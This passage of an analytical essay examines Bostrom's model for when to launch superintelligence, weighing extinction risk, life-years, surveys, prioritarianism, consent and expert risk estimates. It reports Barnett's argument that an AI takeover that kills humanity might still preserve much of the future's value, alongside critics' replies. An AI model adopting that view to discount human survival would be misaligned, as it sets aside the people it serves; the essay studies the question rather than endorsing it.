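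The cancelling works only for living relatives, whose years the model already counts. People also care about their unborn grandchildren, whom a safer launch could help, while an earlier launch cannot help grandparents who have already died. Concern for family therefore favours delay on balance, though nobody has measured by how much.

Habryka went further and attacked the premise itself. He compared it to the outlook of someone who wants to avoid death and doesn't care how many others he kills, and called that "deeply sociopathic". In his view, the premise already determines the answer, so the tables add nothing. He also complained that the paper never discusses the premise's limitations.

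Another commenter pointed out that the comparison is unfair in one respect, because someone with a person-affecting view can be entirely unselfish. Bostrom's calculation gives every living person's years equal weight. But everyone in the model faces the same risk and can expect the same reward, so the best date for all eight billion is also the date an average egoist would choose, which may be why critics found the person-affecting view so hard to tell apart from egoism.

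Bostrom replied that the paper's title already limits it to "existing people". He defended this focus as one component of a wider ethics and argued that it matches how governments behave better than the impersonal view does. Governments spend far more on amenities for living citizens than on nuclear waste or climate change, run up debts for later generations to pay, and care little about foreigners.

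Habryka answered that existing people care about the future, so a title about existing people does not exclude future ones. Climate policy extends decades into the future, and plans for nuclear waste cover centuries. He was confident that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive stayed happy.

Bostrom is right that government budgets are nowhere near what equal concern for all future people would require. But giving future people less weight is different from giving them none, as the 2026 calculation does. How much this omission matters depends on how strongly people object to extinction and how much even a small concern for the future would change the launch date.

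### How bad do people think extinction would be?

Parfit devised a thought experiment to separate concern for the victims of a catastrophe from concern for the lost future. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) gave a slightly adapted version to people in Britain and the United States. It compares no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. The step from none to 80% involves more deaths, but only the step from 80% to 100% ends humanity's future. A large majority of participants ranked extinction as the worst outcome and no catastrophe as the best. The researchers asked only these participants which difference was greater.

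| What participants considered | British who thought the last step was worse | Americans who thought the last step was worse |
|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes, with no further prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Sterilisation instead of death | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| A very long and happy future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% |

Without a prompt, most people seem to think mainly of the victims, but their answers change sharply when they picture a wonderful future. A commenter cited the unprompted result to show that people are not very concerned about distant generations. The result in the last row is at least as relevant to superintelligence, because the successful launch Bostrom describes is supposed to bring a wonderful future.

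The unprompted majority may also care about the future more than their answer suggests. In the first step, 80% of everyone alive dies. In the second, the other 20% die and the future is lost too. Someone who simply adds up these losses will judge the first step worse if they value the future at less than the lives of 60% of everyone alive. They could therefore value the future very highly and still give the majority's answer.

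More recent surveys suggest that people consider extinction bad without putting its prevention first. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) report that between 66% and 70% of their American and Chinese respondents thought extinction within a century would be bad, while between 21% and 27% thought it neither good nor bad. Americans' most heavily weighted reasons for thinking it bad were the loss of human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. A count of living people's QALYs leaves out the first two.

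Americans ranked reducing the risk of human extinction sixth out of eight social goals, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but said it would have to reach 30% before preventing it became society's highest priority. The Chinese medians were 15% and 40%. When Coleman and colleagues taught some participants to multiply probabilities by consequences, their priorities did not change.

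The answers also depend heavily on the question. In the same research, 63% of an American sample agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority when the question listed no other priorities. All these surveys used fairly small online samples and asked about extinction in general, so we can't tell from them what risk people would accept for a much longer life. They suggest that most people hold neither extreme view. Most respondents thought extinction would be bad, but 71% of the Americans and 64% of the Chinese thought its probability was below the level at which preventing it should be the highest priority.

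### Giving up a tenth of life expectancy

To test the effect of a moderate concern for future generations, one reader of Bostrom's paper calculated how late the launch could be if living people were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for them. With a 20% risk today and progress of 10% a year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years.

The formula for E(t) confirms this. At the best date for the living, they can expect 1,121 life-years, and 90% of that is 1,009. If they wait 10.9 years, the chance of living to see the launch is 0.761 and the chance that it succeeds is 0.937, which gives

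9.5 + 0.761 × 0.937 × 1,400 = 1,008 life-years

The extra ten years cut the risk at launch from 18.6% to 6.4%. If people were willing to give up half their life expectancy, they could wait about 38 years and launch at a risk of 0.35%.

The reader's method adds at least four years to every launch date in Bostrom's table, whether or not future generations gain from the delay. As the reader acknowledges, this includes cases where safety work makes no progress and the delay achieves nothing. The 10% sacrifice is also an assumption, not a survey result. In the model, giving up 10% of life expectancy means that 24% of people die before the launch instead of 2%, although the phrase suggests a small loss spread over everyone.

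A better test is to give humanity's survival a value of its own and find the best date again. Let B be that value, measured in life-years per living person. Adding B × (1 − P(t)) to E(t) gives the stopping level

P(t) = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r × (1 + B × m1 × e^(m0·t)))

The table assumes a 20% risk today, progress of 10% a year and no other extinction risks.

| Value of humanity's survival, compared with 1,400 more years for everyone alive | Best wait | Risk at launch |
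|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 months | 18.6% |
| One-tenth as much | 1.4 years | 17.2% |
| As much | 7 years | 9.5% |
| Ten times as much | 28 years | 1.1% |

The reader's 11-year wait is best for someone who values humanity's survival about 1.8 times as much as the long lives of everyone now alive. If answers to the unprompted survey carry over to lives of 1,400 years, the majority value survival at most 0.6 times as much as those lives. Even a value of 0.6 would lengthen the best wait from eight months to almost five years.

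Even a little concern for each future person is enough to reach these values. If humanity would otherwise last a million years at its present size, giving each future life-year 0.14% of the weight of a present one makes survival worth as much as 1,400 years of life for everyone now alive. Someone who expects a future that long can therefore accept the short waits in Bostrom's table only by giving future people almost no weight.

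### Would AI successors count too?

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, thinks the usual argument for delay misuses the reasoning in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). Unlike an asteroid, an AI that killed everyone might continue civilisation and fill the galaxy with conscious AIs whose lives went well. A utilitarian who counts welfare equally wherever it occurs has no reason to prefer human welfare to theirs.

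On that view, Barnett argues, an AI takeover need not destroy most of the future's value. It would certainly kill the people alive at the time, which he agrees would be terrible. But people would also die during a delay, so the choice again depends on weighing deaths from AI against deaths from old age and disease. He concludes that people who would accept a long delay for a small reduction in risk are mostly expressing a preference for the human species. He accepts that a utilitarian could justify delay by showing that AIs would not be conscious, would suffer, or would create less welfare than humans, but he says advocates of delay rarely make that case.

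One of Barnett's critics called it a very strong claim that an AI civilisation would be worth about as much as a human one, and said that he had offered no evidence for it. We know that humans have experiences that matter, but we don't know whether AIs will. Others argued that our descendants will want many of the same things as us because they will share much of our culture and biology, whereas an AI that had killed us probably would not. Some accepted the charge that they value human civilisation for its own sake.

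Barnett answered that ignorance is no reason to expect a worse outcome, since an AI civilisation could also turn out better than ours. He added that companies train AIs on human writing, so the AIs' values will not be random, and that every human generation already gives way to another with different values.

The size of the numbers makes it difficult for Barnett to restore the case for speed this way. Let v be the expected value of a future run by AIs after a takeover, as a fraction of the value of a human one. One percentage point less risk of takeover is then worth a delay of

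(1 − v) × 10 million years

If AIs would achieve 90% as much as humans, the figure is a million years, and at 99.9999% it is still ten years. The interests of living people decide the matter only if v is almost exactly 1. If v is above 1, a utilitarian should prefer the takeover. Barnett is right that the 2003 argument needs a premise about AI welfare that its users often leave out. But uncertainty about that premise does not justify ignoring it if everyone who might live gets equal weight, because a small difference in v then outweighs everything else.

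Barnett rejects this kind of reasoning. He would not delay AI by five years to reduce existential risk by 0.001 percentage points, although by the 2003 exchange rate that reduction would justify a delay of 10,000 years. He thinks we should discount the distant future at least slightly because we can predict so little about it. However, he would seriously consider supporting a five-year delay if it would reduce the risk by ten percentage points.

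Barnett also did the calculation for living people alone, supposing that a ten-year pause would cut the risk of extinction from AI from 2% to 1%. About 68 million people would die each year during the pause, or 680 million in all, which is 8.3% of the population. If AI could have saved all of them, the pause would lose far more lives than it saved on average. Even a two-year pause would lose 1.7% of the population for the same one-point reduction in risk. One of his critics accepted the arithmetic for anyone who gives no weight to future lives, but expected a pause to reduce the risk by notably more than one percentage point a year. On Barnett's figures, a reduction of about 0.8 points a year would save as many living people, on average, as the pause lost.

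## Who bears the risk, and have they agreed to it?

A pause that prevents as many deaths as it causes would still help some people and harm others. Those who die while waiting are mostly old or ill, and those with the most years to lose in a failed launch are mostly young. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict, but he calculates launch dates only for an average person with 40 years left.

### The best date at different ages

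The basic model's formulas work for anyone if we replace the 40 years with that person's life expectancy. The table assumes safety progress of 10% a year.

| | 10 years left | 40 years left | 70 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable risk, now or never | 99.3% | 97.1% | 95.0% |
| Stop waiting when risk is | 48.3% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| Best wait for a 20% risk | none | 8 months | 5.4 years |
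| Best wait for a 50% risk | 4 months | 9.4 years | 14.1 years |

Old and young nearly agree about launching now or never, because 1,400 years is so much longer than either 10 or 70. They disagree about the date. At a 20% risk, someone with 10 years left should want a launch today, while someone with 70 should want to wait for

(1/0.1054) × ln(0.20/0.113) = 5.4 years

That wait would raise the younger person's life expectancy from 1,120 years to about 1,155, a gain of 3%. It would lower the older person's from 1,120 to 729, a loss of 35%, because she has a 42% chance of dying before the launch.

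Using real death rates widens the disagreement. In the model, someone with 70 years left has a 1.4% chance of dying every year. A real person with 70 years left is about ten and is very unlikely to die before middle age. After 30 years of safety work, when she would be about 40, the risk would be down to 0.85%, and one more year of waiting would gain her about 0.16 percentage points. That is roughly the yearly death rate at 40 in a rich country, so her best wait is nearer 30 years than five. A woman of about 80 has a real death rate closer to 5% than to the model's 10%. Her stopping level is then 32%, so at a 20% risk she should still want an immediate launch.

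At a 20% risk, waiting a year raises everyone's chance of a long life by about 2.2 percentage points, but someone who dies during that year loses an 80% chance of one. The gain and the loss are equal for a person with a 2.7% chance of dying that year, which people in rich countries reach in their mid-seventies. If safety does improve by 10% a year, nearly everyone younger than that has a selfish reason to wait at least a little.

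Bostrom warns that people may not want what is good for them according to these calculations. They may disagree about how dangerous AI is, care about grandchildren, or hope for profit or glory from an early launch.

### Does concern for the worst off favour haste?

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Bostrom argues that this view shortens the optimal wait before launching superintelligence, because people who are poor, ill or miserable have less to lose and more to gain. The old and the ill may also die before the odds of a good outcome improve.

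Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have less time left to wait for superintelligence, on average, than people in rich countries, even though they are younger. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. Because poor countries have younger populations, the gap in average years remaining is much smaller, but it still favors rich countries.

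The weights given to different people's years could change the best wait by several years. Suppose half the population has 10 years left and half has 70, and the risk today is 50%. If everyone's years count equally, the best wait is 4.4 years, compared with 9.4 years when everyone has 40 years left. Counting the older half double shortens the wait to 2.5 years, and counting the younger half double lengthens it to 7.4. A prioritarian therefore has to decide whether the old or the young are worse off. Bostrom compares four ways of judging this, all based on length of life.

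| What makes a person worse off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Having few years left | The old and the ill | Earlier |
| Having lived few years so far | The young | Later |
| Having a short life in total | In rich countries, mostly older people | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| Dying before about 70 | The young | Much later |

Bostrom rejects judging the strength of people's claims only by the years they have already lived. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 from a genetic condition, and there is a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old's claim is stronger just because that child has lived less so far. Both would live 30 years without the drug, so Bostrom thinks their claims are equal, or that the 20-year-old's is stronger.

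Counting total lifespan gives that answer, but it provides little reason to hurry. Bostrom suggests that in rich countries people of around 80 have the shortest expected total lifespans, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress. But an 80-year-old in a rich country can already expect to reach almost 90, which is at least as old as most middle-aged people can expect to get. Age groups therefore differ by a few years in either direction. The differences would become large only if people expected a breakthrough in longevity on a particular date, since those who died before it would miss so much. Bostrom also makes this point, which favours haste.

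A more basic weakness of his argument is that it gives people extra weight according to how badly off they are before the launch, when a prioritarian can also look at how their lives turn out. A child who dies at ten in a failed launch has one of the shortest lives, while an 80-year-old who gains 1,400 years has one of the longest. Suppose the moral value of a life grows with the logarithm of its total length, so that going from 10 years to 20 counts as much as going from 700 to 1,400. The highest acceptable risk for a 10-year-old who would otherwise live to 80 is then 58%, compared with 95% if every year counts equally. For an 80-year-old who would otherwise live to 90, it falls from 99.3% to 96%, and for the two together it falls from 97% to 72%. Prioritarianism can therefore favour either caution or haste, depending on whether it weights people by their prospects before the launch or by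 how their lives turn out.

### Is seventy years a full life?

On one view, about seventy years of life are enough. Bostrom compares such a life to a full cup that there is no point in topping up. Accepting this view would considerably delay the launch of superintelligence. Most of the extra centuries of life would lose their value, and the young would have both the most to lose and the strongest claim to protection.

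He rejects the view because he thinks it confuses age with its usual accompaniments, such as illness, loneliness and dependence. If superintelligence restored people's health and their friends lived on too, he sees no reason why life should stop being valuable at seventy. He also cites the hospital patients over 80 who would give up hardly any time for better health.

Bostrom has a good answer to the claim that late years are worth little to the person who lives them, but it doesn't answer the "fair innings" argument, which the philosopher John Harris discussed in 1985 and the health economist Alan Williams developed in 1997. According to this argument, everyone is entitled to a normal span of life, and someone who dies at 20 has missed out in a way that someone who dies at 85 has not. A supporter can agree that the 85-year-old would enjoy another century and still think that the 20-year-old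 should come first. In a footnote, Bostrom distinguishes this argument from the claim about late years.

The fair innings argument allows some gambles. If the aim is for as many people as possible to reach 70, launching now is better than never launching, as long as the risk from launching is lower than a young person's chance of otherwise dying before 70. That chance is roughly one in eight in the healthiest countries and more than one in three in many of the poorest. A 20% risk would then be too high for a child in Japan but acceptable for a child in Chad, if the benefits reached Chad.

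Bostrom adds that if people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably be longer. Someone who died at 85, a year before a successful launch, would then have missed most of a normal life, and fairness to her would favour an earlier launch. The fair-innings argument supports delay only if seventy years remains the standard even when people could live far longer.

### Disability, age and the QALY

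Disabled people and their advocates have objected to QALYs for decades. Suppose two people need the same operation, which would give each ten more years of life. One would live those years in full health, and the other has a lasting disability that gives each year a weight of 0.7. Saving the first produces 10 QALYs and saving the second only 7, so a health service that wants to maximise QALYs and can afford one operation should choose the first. Harris called this double jeopardy, because the disability is one misfortune and the lower priority for treatment is another. Old people also get lower priority, since a cure usually gives them fewer extra years.

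Defenders answer that the same weights make treatments for disabling conditions look more valuable. Both points are correct. The newest British weights subtract more for depression, so a drug that relieves it is credited with more QALYs than before, and a heart operation for someone whose depression will persist is credited with fewer.

American law restricts the use of QALYs. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and some disabled people, from using a cost per QALY as a threshold for coverage. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare negotiate drug prices, but forbids it to use research in a way that treats extending the lives of elderly, disabled or terminally ill people as less valuable. In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule against denying care on the basis of any measure that discounts extra years of life because of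 disability.

Britain kept the QALY, but in 2022 NICE introduced a severity weight. It multiplies a treatment's QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 if patients would otherwise lose a large number or a large share of their remaining healthy years to the illness. Counting the number of years helps young patients most, while counting the share also helps old people who are close to death.

In the calculation for superintelligence, a successful launch is supposed to restore everyone's health, so disabled and old people stand to gain at least as many QALYs as anyone else. But a low weight for their present lives implies that they have little to lose. Suppose the public gives a condition a weight of 0.5, while people who live with it would say 0.9. With 3% discounting and full health after a success, the highest acceptable risk of death is 72% using the public's weight and 50% using their own. The worst state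 in the British set has a weight of −0.567, which means it counts as worse than death, so the formula favours a launch for someone in that state even if it is certain to kill her.

Using patients' own answers would reduce this error, and counting plain years of life, as Bostrom's simplest model does, would remove it. That model still gives a threshold of 97%, so the error that American law tries to correct does not produce the high thresholds.

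### Killing 97 people so that three can live for 1,400 years

As a reader noted, footnote 21 of Bostrom's paper makes a 97% chance that everyone dies equivalent to the certain killing of 97% of people. If the survivors live for 1,400 years, the sums for a hundred people with 40 years left each are

- Lost: 97 × 40 = 3,880 life-years
- Gained: 3 × 1,360 = 4,080 life-years

The total rises by 200 life-years, and the reader took this as a reason to distrust the model.

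The problem also arises when the risk is less extreme and when launch can be delayed. If the risk is 50% today and safety improves by 5% a year, the optimal time to launch in the timing model is when the risk has fallen to 32%. In life-years, that is equivalent to killing about a third of humanity so that the others can live for 1,400 years.

Adding lives in this way allows enormous gains for a few people to make up for many others losing everything. John Rawls made the general objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons. Hospitals also add QALYs across patients, but none of their treatments multiplies a life by 35, so adding them up seldom leads to such extreme recommendations.

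A lottery would give everyone an equal chance, which matters to whether the deal is fair. Suppose an epidemic has left everyone in a town unconscious, and only one in six will recover without treatment. For each person who would recover, doctors can save five others by using that person's blood, but taking it kills the donor. Before anyone fell ill, the townspeople would have good reason to agree to this policy, because it raises each person's chance of survival from one in six to five in six.

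The 97% deal also gives everyone equal chances, but it lowers each person's chance of surviving the day from almost 100% to 3%. The only compensation is that the survivors live much longer. Someone who cares only about her expected number of years would accept, since it rises from 40 to 42, but most people would refuse. The fairness of the draw gives them no reason to accept.

Bostrom replied to the reader that there may be reasons to treat killing people differently from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the consequences are equally good. He also pointed out that a lottery equalises chances but leaves very unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians oppose.

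The reply about outcomes does distinguish the two cases, because the lottery produces a few winners and a great many victims, whereas nobody gains from another person's death if everyone shares one risk. But sharing the risk also means that a failure leaves no survivors. The distinction between killing and allowing progress helps to defend a government that merely declines to ban AI, but it is a much weaker defence for a developer who launches a system knowing that it may kill everyone.

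Equal chances also require that everyone can share in the benefits. Another reader asked what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires got the long lives. Average life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to 40.0005, and the highest acceptable risk would be about one in 80,000. Wider but still unequal access is more troubling. If a tenth of humanity got 1,400 years and everyone else stayed at 40, total life-years would increase at any risk below 77%, although nine people in ten would be risking their lives with no prospect of living longer.

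### Should humanity have to agree first?

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) compares companies that build ever more capable AI to a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge with a family of three in the car. The jump would save five minutes and carries a 1% risk of killing all four of them. Häggström agrees that AI could bring far larger benefits than five minutes saved. But he argues that it also endangers eight billion people, that nobody has reliable estimates of the risk, and that the companies, unlike the driver, don't ask the people they endanger.

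In medicine, each patient can refuse treatment. Häggström concludes that this kind of informed consent doesn't suit technologies that affect everyone. No large project could go ahead if every person had a veto, but without one, some people would face the risk without having agreed to it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that we shouldn't speak of informed consent when people have no veto.

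Häggström asks instead for collective consent through democratic elections in which the campaigns centre on the risks of AI and voters understand those risks. He thinks this would be necessary even if AI were certain not to kill anyone, because success would still transform work and the rest of society. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he is more definite and says that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent and calls the omission "shockingly elitist".

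Häggström calls it paternalism to defend an early launch by saying that people would agree to it if they understood their own interests. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he rejects a kind that offers people radical life extension at a 95% risk of killing them all. The defense also fails in Bostrom's own model, where an immediate launch at a 20% risk is against the interests of people with 70 years left to live.

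Agreeing to take a risk once does not mean agreeing to take it repeatedly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, which he calls his Faust parameter. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. Bostrom's models avoid this problem by assuming a single launch, but anyone holding a real vote would have to specify whether it covered one system or many.

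As Bostrom told Kulveit, an analysis of launch dates can inform whoever makes the decision. This is compatible with Häggström's demand, because voters would need such an analysis. Bostrom also expects the decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks the practical question is how various people might nudge it. But expecting that the public won't be consulted does not justify launching without their agreement.

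The demand for consent has its own difficulty, because a majority vote for delay also imposes deaths. About 62 million people die each year, and some of the old and ill among them would have voted for a launch. They could not opt out of the delay, just as others could not opt out of the launch. Most people have many years left, so those with the most urgent interest in speed would probably always be a minority.

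Whether delaying superintelligence saves lives on balance depends on the risk that it would kill everyone. About 62 million people die during a one-year delay. If a year of safety work removes a tenth of the risk, it prevents 160 million deaths on average when the risk is 20%, but 40 million when it is 5%, which is fewer than the delay allows.

Supporters of speed compare a ban on AI to stopping a surgeon at gunpoint from saving a patient. Their opponents answer that the disease kills the patient, and that nobody has a right to a cure that doesn't yet exist, especially if developing it endangers everyone else. Bostrom can't easily dismiss this answer, because his reply to a reader about footnote 21 depends on killing people being worse than letting them die. If it is worse, deaths from a launch count more heavily than deaths from waiting, and there is a reason to require consent for the launch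 but not for the delay.

### What polls say about slowing down

Häggström believes a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow the race to superintelligence, and the polls mostly support him. In a 2023 YouGov survey, 63% of American voters said regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence. In January 2025, YouGov found that 60% of British adults favoured a ban on developing AI smarter than humans, and 87% wanted developers to prove their systems were safe before releasing them. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that autumn, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation.

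Groups that campaign for stricter rules commissioned all three surveys. The wording may have helped their side, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of 64% to 5%. A bigger limitation is that Britain and the United States together have about 5% of the world's population, so their citizens alone cannot form the worldwide majority that Häggström asks for.

The answers also don't show how long people would be willing to wait. A 60-year-old who wants proof of safety first might change her mind if the proof would take 50 years. The surveys asked about the dangers of advanced AI, but not whether people would accept them in return for a much longer and healthier life, the benefit that Bostrom's calculation depends on.

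## Can the calculation be trusted when the probabilities are unknown?

Bostrom's tables give a launch date for any catastrophe probability and any rate of safety progress. Voters would need to know both numbers to use the tables, but nobody knows either one. Experts' guesses at the catastrophe probability range from almost 0% to almost 100%.

A surgeon who has lost ten of her last hundred patients can tell the next one that the risk is about 10%. Nobody has launched a superintelligence before, so there is no track record from which to estimate the risk. This is a case of deep uncertainty, in which the evidence does not establish which probabilities or which model to use.

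### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. When people can win $100 by correctly betting on the color of a ball drawn from the urn, most would rather bet on red than on black. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

Betting on red makes sense if you think there are fewer than 30 black balls, and betting on "black or yellow" makes sense if you think there are more than 30, so no single probability of drawing black fits both choices. People seem to prefer whichever bet has known odds, which are one in three for red and two in three for "black or yellow".

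Someone who maximises expected value has no such preference. If she has no reason to think black more likely than yellow, she gives each a chance of one in three and doesn't mind which bet she takes. Likewise, she would consider a known one-in-three risk from a launch as bad as a risk that could be anything from zero to two in three and averages one in three. The QALY calculation therefore deals with deep uncertainty by averaging over it.

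### How far apart are the estimates?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known researchers' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.9%, Yudkowsky above 95%, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety above 80%, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 46%, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Amodei between 10% and 25%. Yann LeCun, another deep learning pioneer, thinks it is effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

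Larger groups give lower figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts in May and June 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Extinction must be less likely than that, since such a catastrophe could leave survivors.

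The next table puts some of these figures into the basic timing formula as if each were the chance that a launch today kills everyone.

| Risk today | Who has given this figure | Wait if safety improves 1% a year | Wait at 10% a year | Wait at 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Median panel expert, slow AI progress | none | none | none |
| 10% | Median panel expert, rapid AI progress | none | none | 1.6 years |
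| 20% | Bengio | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 46% | Christiano | none | 8.6 years | 3.8 years |
| 80% | Hendrycks (he says more) | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |
| 99.9% | Yampolskiy | 36.4 years | 15.9 years | 4.9 years |

At 10% progress, the optimal launch date varies by 16 years across the full range of risk estimates. Any estimate below 18.6% favors launching now, so the disagreement between LeCun and the panel's median expert doesn't affect the result. However, this depends on the model's inflated death rate. At the real rate of about 0.8% a year, a 10% risk would justify waiting about four years.

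Few of these people were estimating the number the formula needs. In 2023, Christiano estimated a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 20% chance that most people would die in that period. Using 20% instead of 46% shortens the wait from 8.6 years to eight months. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that experts define doom differently and often give no time frame. It reports that Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, put the risk at 10% to 20%, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports his estimate as about 50%.

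A forecast for the century also allows for the safety work that people expect to happen before the launch. Suppose someone expects a launch in 14 years with a 10% risk, and expects safety to improve by 10% a year until then. The risk of a launch today must then be

0.10/0.9^14 = 44%

and the formula would recommend waiting about eight years, not launching at once. The low figures in surveys are therefore weak support for an immediate launch.

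More expertise in AI safety might narrow the range of estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts, though skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes two camps in that survey, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. But familiarity with the arguments can't explain all the disagreement, because people who have spent years on AI safety still range from Christiano's 20% to Yudkowsky's 95%. *The Economics of p(doom)* breaks the probability into four components, finds only rough guesses for each, and makes no prediction.

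### Why only the average counts

Multiplying out the formula for expected life-years gives

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t)/m1 − p0 × e^(−(m0+r)·t)/m1

E(t) is linear in today's risk, p0. If p0 could have several values, the average of E(t) over them therefore equals E(t) at their average, and the best date is the one for that average. This still holds with aversion to risk over length of life, because expected utility is also linear in the probability of catastrophe.

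To model ignorance about the risk, Bostrom gives equal chances to 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%, which average 50%. If people can learn nothing before the launch, this spread leads to the same date as being certain that the risk is 50%, a wait of 9.4 years at 10% progress. An even chance of 1% or 99% also leads to that date.

When people disagree completely about the probability, an expected-value calculation still gives a definite launch date, but it may be one that none of them would choose. Someone who puts the probability at 1% would launch now, someone who puts it at 99% would wait almost 16 years, and averaging their views gives a wait of 9.4 years.

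The result also depends on whose views go into the average. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered nearly the same question as the researchers in 2023. The audience's mean was 50.5%, which would justify a wait of 9.5 years, while the researchers' 16.2% would justify none. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, so its average is weak evidence about the danger. But every group of experts is selected somehow, and the formula provides no way to decide which group to trust.

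### When the speed of safety work is unknown

Uncertainty about safety progress doesn't average out in this way. Suppose the risk today is 20%. If safety work certainly halves it every year, the best wait is 2.6 years. Now suppose there is an even chance that safety work achieves nothing. The average risk after t years is

P(t) = 0.20 × (0.5 + 0.5 × e^(−0.693·t))

For any path of risk, waiting stops being worthwhile when

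m0 × P(t) − P′(t) = m0 − m1

where P′(t) is the rate at which the average risk is changing, a negative number while the risk is falling. If progress is certain, this gives

0.20 × 0.718 × e^(−0.693·t) = 0.0243

so e^(−0.693·t) is 0.169 and t is 2.6 years. With the even chance of no progress, it gives

0.10 × (0.025 + 0.718 × e^(−0.693·t)) = 0.0243

so e^(−0.693·t) is 0.303 and t is 1.7 years. The average risk at launch is 13% instead of 3.4%.

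Using the average rate of progress would be a mistake. If the rate is equally likely to be 0% or 50% a year, the average is 25%, and a certain rate of 25% would justify waiting 3.3 years. That is longer than the best wait under either possibility and nearly twice the correct answer.

This is because the average risk falls quickly at first and then levels off. After five years it is 10.3%, and almost all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that safety work is useless, in which case waiting longer can't reduce it.

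Danger and slow progress may also go together, because an AI that is hard to understand is likely to be both risky and difficult to fix. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 10% and halve every year, or to be 90% and fall by only 1% a year. The average risk today is 50%, but the best fixed wait is just two years, with an average risk at launch of 45%. If these risks and rates of decline were unrelated, the best fixed wait would be 3.5 years. Neither fixed wait is attractive, because people who knew they faced the 90% risk would wait 26 years, while those who knew they faced the 10% risk would wait 19 months.

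These examples assume that people choose a date and stick to it. In practice they would notice whether safety work was succeeding. In the example with a 20% risk, suppose they can tell after a year. If the work has achieved nothing, they launch at once, and otherwise they wait until the risk reaches 3.4%. This raises life expectancy from 1,168 years to 1,182.

### Fast development, then a pause

Bostrom's more elaborate models allow for changing rates of progress and for learning. He divides time at the point where a system capable of superintelligence exists but nobody has put it to full use. Before that, safety researchers work with theories and weaker systems. Afterwards they can study the system itself, run it under restrictions, look for ways it fails and use it to help with the research. He expects a burst of progress at that point, which slows once they have solved the easier problems.

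The table is for a system with a 50% risk on the day it is ready. The last column uses the earlier formula for the stopping level, with 3% discounting, life after a launch twice as good, and no risk aversion.

| Stage after the system is ready | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end of the stage | Stop waiting when risk is |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 0.3 years | 70% | 35% | 3% |
| Next year | 25% | 26% | 12% |
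| Next five years | 5% | 20% | 37% |
| After that | 2% | keeps falling slowly | 53% |

During the first 1.3 years the risk stays well above the stopping level, so people should wait. Then safety work slows down and the stopping level jumps to 37%, above the 26% risk, so they should launch. This pause removes almost half of the risk, and five more years would remove less than a quarter of what is left.

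If the system isn't ready yet, some safety work happens in the meantime, so the pause can be shorter. In these results from Bostrom's tables, safety improves by 5% a year until the system is ready, and people are moderately averse to risk.

| Time until the system is ready | Pause for a 20% risk today | Pause for a 50% risk today | Pause for a 95% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready now | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
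| 5 years | 9 months | 1.3 years | 5 years |
| 10 years | 4 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | 4 months | 11 months | 1.3 years |

Bostrom then lets the decision-maker speed up development as well. With a 50% risk and a system due in five years, the best plan is to finish it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, because finishing sooner brings the burst of safety work forward. His motto "swift to harbor, slow to berth" comes from this result.

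Under the plan, launch comes earlier but at a higher risk, 26% compared with 20% if development took the full five years and people then paused for the same 1.3 years. If the risk is 95%, speeding up brings no benefit.

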